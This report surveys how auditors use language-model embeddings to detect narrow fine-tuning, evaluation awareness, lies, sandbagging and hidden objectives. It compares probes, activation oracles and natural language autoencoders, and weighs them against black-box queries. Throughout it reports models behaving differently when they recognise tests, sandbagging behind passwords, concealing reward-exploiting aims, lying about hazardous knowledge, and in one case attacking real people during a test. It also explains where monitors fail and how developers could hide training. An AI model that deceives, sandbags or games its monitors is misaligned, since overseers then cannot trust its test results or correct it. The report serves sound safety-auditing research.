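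### When the trace disappears

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by favouring baking whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's embeddings along δ with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text got better in two of them, as one would expect if a constant bias towards the fine-tuning topic had made those predictions worse.

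Mixing ordinary training data into the fine-tuning set mostly removes the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The three models also learned the false facts less well, but this effect was much larger for a Llama model with one billion weights than for the other two.

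Most commercial updates use broad mixtures of data, and the broad chat training that Minder and colleagues examined left little or no readable trace. The method is therefore best suited to detecting narrow fine-tuning, such as training on a single subject. A developer could add ordinary text to the training set to hide even that, so an auditor who finds nothing readable in δ can't rule out narrow fine-tuning.

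## Can embeddings reveal deception, hidden aims or awareness of being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test can behave well during the test and worse afterwards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (LessWrong, November 2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the first line of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

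Developers usually measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, by searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests. This gives only a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) quotes figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on two Anthropic models. When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who tracked only those would have concluded that awareness was falling.

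If a model's embeddings reflect its awareness of being tested, an auditor could in principle detect that awareness from them. Researchers have tried the same approach with lies and hidden aims, which are also hard to discover by asking the model.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, describes a search for unstated awareness of being tested. Anthropic started with transcripts of automated safety audits and removed those whose scenarios mentioned testing or monitoring. It then took the embedding at the colon after "Assistant", which marks the start of each reply. The model often stores information there about what it will write. A second model, called an activation verbalizer, turned each embedding into a short description, and a grader checked the descriptions for signs of awareness.

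Of the model's turns, 83.0% showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary that transcribes the card's chart, divides the 7.6% into 6.5% with internal signs only, 0.8% with stated awareness only and 0.3% with both. By this measure, about six in every seven turns that showed awareness had no sign of it in the model's text.

To check for false alarms, Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of its own coding sessions with the model. The method flagged seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. But coding sessions are calmer than the audit scenarios, and Anthropic accepts that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations.

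The 6.5% figure comes from the verbalizer, not a probe. Anthropic also built a probe from the average difference between prompts that call a situation a test and matching prompts that don't, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. An outside auditor with embeddings could reproduce this probe but not the verbalizer, which is a retrained copy of the model.

To learn whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from three related directions in its embeddings. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users' harmful requests. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. So the good audit results depended partly on the model recognising the tests, but removing some of that recognition didn't make it behave very differently.

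Anthropic used another measure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the 6.5%, because they count whole transcripts instead of turns. The post's main complaint, which is reasonable, is that the system card doesn't estimate how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

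### Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. When nearly every transcript contains this awareness, an auditor learns very little by detecting it and needs to know whether it changed what the model did.

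Deception, hidden aims and awareness of being tested are hard to judge from a model's written reasoning. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief in a simulation is therefore poor evidence of why it attacked.

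XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognising the test. A reliable way to detect test awareness from embeddings would help settle this dispute.

### Deception probes and their labels

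An auditor trains a deception probe the same way as any other concept probe, but finding examples of deception to train it on is difficult. The standard solution is to have the model produce the same statement twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to deceive.

The labels in this dataset record which instruction the model received, so using them as labels for deception assumes that the model did what it was told. Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 if the model was told to deceive and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it is deceiving someone and 0 otherwise. If the assumption holds in training, honest examples are at (0, 0) and deceptive ones at (1, 1). A difference-of-means probe then has direction (1, 1), so it scores honest examples 0 and deceptive ones 2, and the natural threshold is 1. In the audit, a model that lies without being told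 to is at (0, 1), and one that is told to deceive but answers truthfully is at (1, 0). Both score 1, so the probe can't tell them apart, even though it was perfect in training.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, which differ mainly in their training data. Some developers call theirs a deception probe even though its labels mark lies. In role-play, a model can state falsehoods without deceiving anyone, and the paper reports failures of this kind. One probe reads the embeddings after a follow-up question, "Did you lie?", on the theory that a lie is easier to detect when the model has to assess its own reply. An auditor with only embedding access can do this by adding the question to the input.

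A probe meant to detect lying can also respond to grammar instead. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes trained on affirmative sentences often failed on negated ones, such as "The sky is not blue". Using one direction for truth and another for negation largely avoids this error. But a developer could train a model so that probes fail to detect their target, and better labels would not necessarily solve that.

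### The lies that detectors miss

Kretschmar and colleagues created Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on several types of lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, in seven datasets. Its labels take account of what the model would otherwise say. For example, in the part that Goyal and colleagues used to train their lie detectors, a reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly.

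In the most revealing dataset, a user asks a question about hazardous knowledge and states a harmful purpose, and the model lies by denying that it knows the answer. The best detector across the whole benchmark was another language model that read the transcripts, but it could not detect these denials because a false "I don't know" looks just like an honest one.

The probes mostly failed on this dataset too. A probe trained on instruction pairs missed the denials, and so did one that read the embeddings after a follow-up question about deception. Only a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself could detect them. The embeddings contain the information needed to detect the lie, but the auditor needs labelled examples of the same type of lie to use it. An auditor with access to outputs could get those labels by asking each question again without the harmful purpose, but a correct answer would then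 reveal the lie without a probe.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* notes that detectors often fail when researchers apply them to a different type of lie, especially if the transcript doesn't reveal the lie. Newer tests therefore use data that the detectors haven't seen. In 2026, AISI released lies and honest answers from a Llama and a Gemma model, labelled by what the models believed. Cadenza Labs and its partners ran a competition, Aletheia's Quest, that ranked detectors by average AUC on ten held-out datasets, with separate tracks for black-box and white-box methods.

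### An auditing game for sandbagging

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. A model that sandbagged on a test of dangerous abilities could reach the public with too few safeguards. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's December 2025 report found that models could sandbag when prompted to, but found no evidence that they tried to spontaneously.

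*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that it had the hidden ability, each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. The three benign models could not score more than five points below the original models they were made from. To mislead the auditors, the red team could also give any model harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

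A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. This level of access is close to what an auditor would have with embeddings and outputs. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct answers written by Claude Opus 4.1.

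In the first phase, they classified one of the five models correctly. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly labelled all three benign models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

| Method | When the team used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, trying prompts | During the game | Missed sandbagging, and harmless quirks caused false alarms |
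| Deception probes | During the game | Correctly indicated one sandbagger, but quirks caused false alarms |
| Training on correct answers to the test | During the game | Restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but also improved some benign models |
| Probes trained to detect sandbagging | Afterwards | Promising |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split embeddings into simpler features | Afterwards | Promising |
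| Fuzzing, which adds random noise inside the model | Afterwards | Promising |
| Posing as different types of user | Afterwards | Not promising |

Transcripts were little help because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes did better, and on one sandbagger they indicated deception across many tests. But the blue team had no good way to check or calibrate the probes, and relied too heavily on the transcripts.

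The methods that looked promising afterwards have weaker support, because researchers by then knew which models were sandbagging and could keep adjusting a method until it worked. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The red team also built the underperformance into the models directly. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might be easier to catch if it wrote down its reasoning, or harder if it adapted to the auditors.

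An auditor with access only to embeddings can't use the most effective method, training the model on a correct answer. That method worked with a single example, so the auditor could ask the developer to do the training and report how much the scores rose.

### A model trained to mark tests

Evaluation awareness is even harder to label than lying, because nobody can observe whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognises a test. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that does this, then on examples of reasoning with any mention of tests or the sign removed.

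When the prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and in 14.8% of replies in WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. On one set of harmful requests, stating that the conversation was an evaluation raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from embeddings taken before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes, including one based on Anthropic's work, and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which translates an embedding into scores for tokens. They also tested activation oracles, models that answer questions about embeddings. None of these tools reliably predicted the sign. The researchers had built them all on the original Qwen model, so the tools contained no information about what the sign meant.

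That is discouraging, because the model mostly relied on obvious cues. But the sign is also an imperfect label. In a set of staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the original Qwen model's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation 13.5% of the time, while the trained model produced the sign in only 0.2% of cases. The sign seems to track exam-style questions much better than suspicion of a staged scenario, so a tool could detect that suspicion and still fail to predict the sign.

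### Activation oracles

A probe can detect only the property that its training examples were labeled for. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer any question about an embedding in ordinary language.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the target's embeddings, v, to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder:

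h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it to h. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an embedding v of (0, 2) becomes (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9).

Training then adjusts the oracle to answer correctly. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three types. In some, the oracle answers questions about the target's hidden instructions, such as the tone it was told to use. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the embeddings, which requires no labels. For a model with 8 billion weights, the training took 10 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

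The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. But on one of the three types of secret, the oracle did worse than a black-box method that had the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is…" as though the user were writing it.

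### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them. They use two further copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, turns an embedding h into a written explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to recover the embedding. The error is

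‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If one explanation leads to (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If another leads to (1, 0), the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Reinforcement learning makes explanations like the first more likely, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor.

Starting from plain copies made the training unstable, and the verbalizer produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each embedding. The explanations then accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the embeddings, which rose to 60% to 80% after the full training.

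This is the kind of verbalizer that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used one to measure evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic, 2026). They took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader flagged any of them. They found awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

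The researchers couldn't check these figures directly, so they tested whether the measure changed in the expected direction. When they reworded the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven. Steering the model towards or away from awareness also changed it as expected. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, but the percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, checking 50 per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The rule can also miss awareness. On a blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had openly stated, because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage.

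### Finding a hidden aim

Marks and colleagues introduced auditing games for hidden objectives in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the target model from that work, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a concealed aim. In the first stage of its training, the model learned from invented documents about a made-up academic paper. The paper lists 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and hide this.

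An AI agent then investigated the model. To win, it had to discover that the model's odd behaviours all came from exploiting known errors in its scoring. Agents with natural language autoencoders won only 12% to 15% of the time, but agents with other tools won less than 3% of the time.

Earlier agents had won this game only when they could search the documents used to train the model or use a sparse autoencoder trained on them. The natural language autoencoder was trained only on generic text, so it is more useful when the incriminating documents are rare or unavailable. But its two parts started as copies of the audited model, so an auditor would need the weights or the developer's cooperation to build one.

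### Explanations that restate the input

A written explanation may describe only the text the model has just read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A forerunner of the activation oracle answered 64% correctly on average from Llama's embeddings, and an ordinary copy of Llama averaged the same from the text alone. With another model, Ministral, the embeddings gave 61% and the text alone gave 68%.

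Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the embeddings. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as the earlier method on most questions. A verbalizer could therefore be recovering the input and answering with information it already had. When the verbalizer had information that the target model lacked, it often presented its own answers as the target's.

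This can't explain the results on secret words, since the words never appear in the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), models with different secrets received the same user message. So embeddings sometimes reveal more than the input does, but an auditor should compare every explanation with what a good reader could infer from the text alone.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own embeddings than when it read the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the embeddings for these judgements. They also cite a study in which natural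 language autoencoders and several similar methods were no better than the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles worked worse when trained on embeddings from the suspect model than on those from other models, contrary to what an auditor might expect. They trained models to hide a word such as "leaf" or "moon" in a word game, then trained oracles on the embeddings of different models. The table gives the results for models that offered hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game.

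| Source of the oracle's training embeddings | Hidden word correctly named |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Probes could still detect the word inside the failing oracle, so it had received the information. The oracle had learned not to report a concept that was present throughout its training. The gaps were smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret, but the matching oracle did not reliably perform best on them either.

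If the oracle reports nothing suspicious, the auditor needs to know which model's embeddings it was trained on. It is safer to use an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, from before the suspicious fine-tuning. But the autoencoder in the hidden-objective game started from the suspect model and still helped, so training on the suspect model doesn't always cause this failure.

### True and false explanations

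Training a natural language autoencoder rewards explanations that let the reconstructor recover the embedding, but it doesn't check whether each statement in them is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also points out that a good reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to regenerate the embedding.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found that the reconstructor can reliably match an explanation to its embedding but can barely tell a true detail from an invented one. The correct explanation gave a closer reconstruction than explanations of embeddings from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat an altered version of itself containing one false claim only 60.2% of the time. That test had 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above the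 50% expected from guessing.

Denamganaï tested one autoencoder, and only on claims about the conversation, which an auditor can check by reading the conversation. Claims about a model's plans or suspicions may be no more reliable, and an auditor can't check them.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an even more worrying result. When training deliberately began with implausible explanations, such as a claim that a baking recipe was about dogs, 99.3% of the explanations' statements were still implausible at the end, yet the reconstructions were nearly as accurate as those from a normal start. The verbalizer and reconstructor can apparently use almost any wording as a code, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the explanation is true. The experiment used a model with 7 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently.

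Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that explanations often contain false details. In their tests, claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and so were claims that recurred at several nearby tokens. They recommend confirming important findings by other methods. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding accurate ones near the end of training. They also found that longer training made some explanations less useful for auditing, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

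### Reading embeddings without the weights

Both methods start with a copy of the target model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the verbalizer as a complete copy that receives an embedding where it would normally receive a word. An auditor with only embedding access can't make this copy and depends on the developer to train and run the oracle. The developer then also chooses the oracle's training data, which may give it blind spots. An auditor could reasonably ask the developer to show first that the oracle finds secrets planted in test models.

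However, if a company built its product by lightly fine-tuning a public model, the auditor can use an oracle trained on the public version. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles without any embeddings from fine-tuned models, then tested them on such models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders also work on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining, with a noticeable loss of accuracy only in the largest model tested. When given the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' embeddings, the autoencoders recovered most of the secret words. They were worse than the best existing methods at detecting harmful fine-tuning, but better than a black-box test.

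If a model's weights have never been public, the auditor would have to use a different model to read its embeddings. Embedding access is enough to try this, because the auditor can submit texts, collect the vectors and write questions about them. But the results so far are poor. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to answer questions from Llama's embeddings, and it got between 0% and 20% right, depending on the type of question. A copy of Llama with the same training got between 41% and 84%. The Ministral test used only one layer of each model, so a better choice of layers might improve the result.

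Translating the embeddings first hasn't solved the problem. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small networks to convert one model's embeddings into another's. For three pairs of models, the converted vector was closest to the correct question among 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. But when inserted into the second model, the converted vectors steered its output towards the right question in only one of the three pairs.

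Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, translated vectors between two models from the same family and got an even closer match, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. But replacing the second model's own vectors with the translated ones cut its rate of correct answers from 8.8% to 0.3%, and correcting their length raised it only to 0.8%. Neither study trained the second model to use the translated vectors, as an oracle's training would. Still, translated vectors can closely match a model's own by the usual measures and be unusable by that model, so an auditor can't take high similarity as a sign that a borrowed oracle will work.

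## How much do embeddings add to what questions and answers already show?

In several of the audits described so far, ordinary questions worked nearly as well as embeddings. A black-box test with first names found the same credit bias that steering had revealed, and log probabilities were enough to detect tiny updates for cents a year. But those comparisons came from separate studies, so they don't show how much embeddings help the same auditor on the same task. Goyal and colleagues measured this directly in November 2026 by giving simulated auditors every combination of access level, number of queries and amount of computing power on three tasks.

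### Three tasks and their level curves

| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access without embeddings | Prediction, then raw score | Prediction, then raw score | Reply text, then log probabilities |
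| Embeddings added | 3 layers | 3 layers | 6 layers |
| Amount of data | Batches of 4 to 100 queries | Up to 1,400 queries for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts |
| Measure | Average error | AUC | AUC |

The auditor in each task is a probe, here a small neural network with 500 to 200,000 weights. The number of weights stands for the auditor's computing power.

A level curve joins the combinations of resources that give equally good audits, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. For example, the lie detectors reached an average AUC of 0.85 with either the text of 1,800 replies or the text and log probabilities of about 560. Adding log probabilities to those 560 replies therefore helped as much as adding the text of more than 1,200 other replies. An auditor who can't get one resource could negotiate for more of another.

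Goyal and colleagues trained each combination 64 times, and their contour plots show the run that did best on the test data. A real auditor can't use the test data to choose a probe, so the plots are too optimistic. For lie detectors given only the text of 3,000 replies, the best run beat the average by 0.015 to 0.036. The fairness results come from these plots, while the lie detection results below are averages.

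### Fairness gaps

Each classifier took five numbers as input, one of which marked a person's group. Goyal and colleagues trained some classifiers to keep the gap between groups small and others to widen it. They then tested whether the probe could use a batch of queries and responses to estimate the gap of a classifier it had not been trained on.

Deeper access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes.

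This is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. With 50 queries per group and about half the predictions positive, the standard error of the estimated gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10. With 1,000 queries per group, it is about 0.02. An auditor can reach this precision by subtracting one average from the other, without a probe or any embeddings.

The result covers only bias defined by outputs. Cyberey and colleagues learned more from a model's internals, but they did it by steering.

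### Swapped answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's input with the model's response to a different one. Suppose the auditor submits a loan applicant whom the model rejects. The developer looks for a similar applicant whom the model accepts about as confidently as it rejected the first, and returns that applicant's result.

With predictions alone, the AUC stayed at about 0.50, because "accept" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Averaged over all numbers of queries and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05, bringing the AUC to about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps details of the substituted applicant that later layers drop. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger probes hardly helped.

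These numbers depend on how carefully the developer cheats. In a simpler version of the experiment, the developer picked the most similar applicant with the opposite result and ignored the model's confidence. Such applicants lie close to the model's threshold, so their raw scores are near zero, and an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone. A more careful developer than the one in the main experiment could also try to match the hidden layers.

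However, the probe checked each response separately and had to work on classifiers it had never seen, while a real auditor can compare many responses from the same model. The first layer of these small networks computes weighted sums of the five inputs and sets negative results to zero, so an auditor could in principle estimate the weights from a few dozen honest responses and then spot any vector that doesn't fit its input. Goyal and colleagues accept that other methods might do better with the same resources.

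They also suggest that faking many layers is harder for a developer than flipping an answer. But the developer in this experiment didn't fake any layers. It ran the model on the wrong input, which produces a complete and consistent set of them.

### Lies

The third task used real language models and the part of Liars' Bench where a system prompt tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The user then asks whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" is true. The table shows the AUC for the largest probes.

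| What the auditor had | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 3,000 replies | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same, with log probabilities | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 100 replies, with log probabilities and one layer | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 replies, with log probabilities and one layer | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
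| 3,000 replies, with log probabilities and six layers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The single layer, the one nearest the output, added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The single layer helped most when auditors had little data, adding 0.20 with 100 transcripts but only 0.08 with 3,000. On average, auditors did better with 100 transcripts and this layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no layer, but for Mistral the reverse was true. An estimate from one model of how many transcripts the layer can replace may therefore be wrong for another.

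Mistral was also the only model for which adding deeper layers kept helping noticeably, mostly because the extra layers restored information lost in compression. Goyal and colleagues had reduced every embedding to 256 numbers. With these short vectors, a logistic regression on Mistral scored 0.971 from one layer and 0.992 from six. With full-length vectors, it scored 0.994 from one layer.

The experiment makes embeddings look more useful than they would in a comparison with a competent questioner, partly because the probe that used the text was weak. It received only a scrambled summary of how often each token appeared, with no word order and no factual knowledge, such as whether Bishkek is a city. In this dataset, every lie is a wrong answer to a simple factual question and every honest reply is a right one. An auditor who looked up the facts could tell them apart almost perfectly without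 embeddings.

The second is that the models computed their embeddings with the system prompt in place, while the text probe's input did not include it. The reply's embeddings can therefore contain traces of the instruction to deceive, and a probe can score well by detecting those traces. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have done this. An auditor who wrote the system prompt would learn nothing new from such traces.

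### New kinds of lies

Goyal and colleagues then applied the probes, without retraining, to three other kinds of lie, in which the model picks a wrong option on a question about hazardous knowledge, denies knowing the answer to such a question, or misdescribes itself, for example as selfish. With 3,000 transcripts and all the layers, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

| Kind of lie | Reply text only | Text, log probabilities and six layers |
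|---|---|---|
| Picks a wrong option | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Denies knowing the answer | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Misdescribes itself | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The auditor with embeddings still did better than the one with text alone, but neither did well. For wrong options, log probabilities without embeddings did best, with an average of 0.63. Training the probes on more of the original lies made them worse at detecting new ones. With all six layers, the average AUC on new lies fell from 0.70 after 300 training transcripts to 0.67 after 3,000, probably because the probes increasingly detected the instruction to lie instead of the lying itself.

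Some of these lies can't be detected from the text. When Goyal and colleagues kept only the replies that denied knowledge, truthfully or not, the probes with full access scored between 0.62 and 0.69. Embeddings add some information here, but a detector this weak would raise frequent false alarms.

### Access in a fixed order

Each level of access in the study included all the levels before it, so no auditor had embeddings without outputs. The study therefore did not test how well an auditor would do with embeddings alone. That auditor might do much worse on fairness gaps, for example, because they would not have the predictions being averaged.

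The fixed order also affects how much credit each layer gets. Goyal and colleagues started at the output and worked inwards, so the last layer got the credit for everything it shares with earlier ones. If they had started with a layer 60% of the way through, that layer might have supplied nearly all the benefit instead. A developer who agrees to release one layer can't cite this study as evidence that the last one is the best choice.

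### Audits by questions alone

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how much an auditor can learn about a model without internal access. They trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke, then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, seeing only predictions for patients it had made up.

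It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. For two unflawed neural networks, Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights and asked it to write a formula that imitated each one. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores, compared with 94.7% when it could only ask questions. Embeddings probably wouldn't have added much either, since the weights added so little.

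The audits were easier than a real one because the prompt named the three kinds of problem. A program could check 1,089 of the audits' reports, and 60% of those failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of the 1,089 described problems that a further check did not find in the model.

The evidence on language models is mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites studies in which probes matched or beat black-box monitors, for example at detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent used various tools to investigate models with hidden behaviours. On models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best black-box tools raised it more.

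### Triggers that tests rarely hit

Liu and Yang's models underestimated risk for subgroups that made up 6% to 13% of patients, so even random queries would soon have included some of those patients. But a model could fail only on inputs that are rare in tests and common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that developers tested mostly without snow but whose owner lives where it snows all winter.

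Call these inputs triggers, and let ε be their share of the test inputs. The chance that m random queries all miss is (1 − ε)ᵐ. To get this below 5%, the auditor needs roughly

m ≥ ln(20)/ε

For a trigger that makes up one in 1,000 inputs, that is 2,996 queries. For 99% confidence it is 4,606.

Until a query hits a trigger, a safe model and an unsafe one give identical answers. Srivastava uses this to prove a limit on how well anyone can estimate a model's average harm in real use. If triggers make up a share δ of real inputs and each adds harm L, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for at least one of the two models the expected error is at least

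(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose half of all real inputs are triggers and each does the maximum harm, so δL is 0.5. With ε at 0.001, the limit is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11, after 100 random queries and about 0.006 after 3,000.

An auditor who chooses inputs cleverly might find a trigger sooner if triggers have a pattern, as snow does. Srivastava's theorem shows only that this doesn't help when triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs. Such triggers are as rare in use as in tests, so the guaranteed error is at most ε/4, or 0.00025 in this example.

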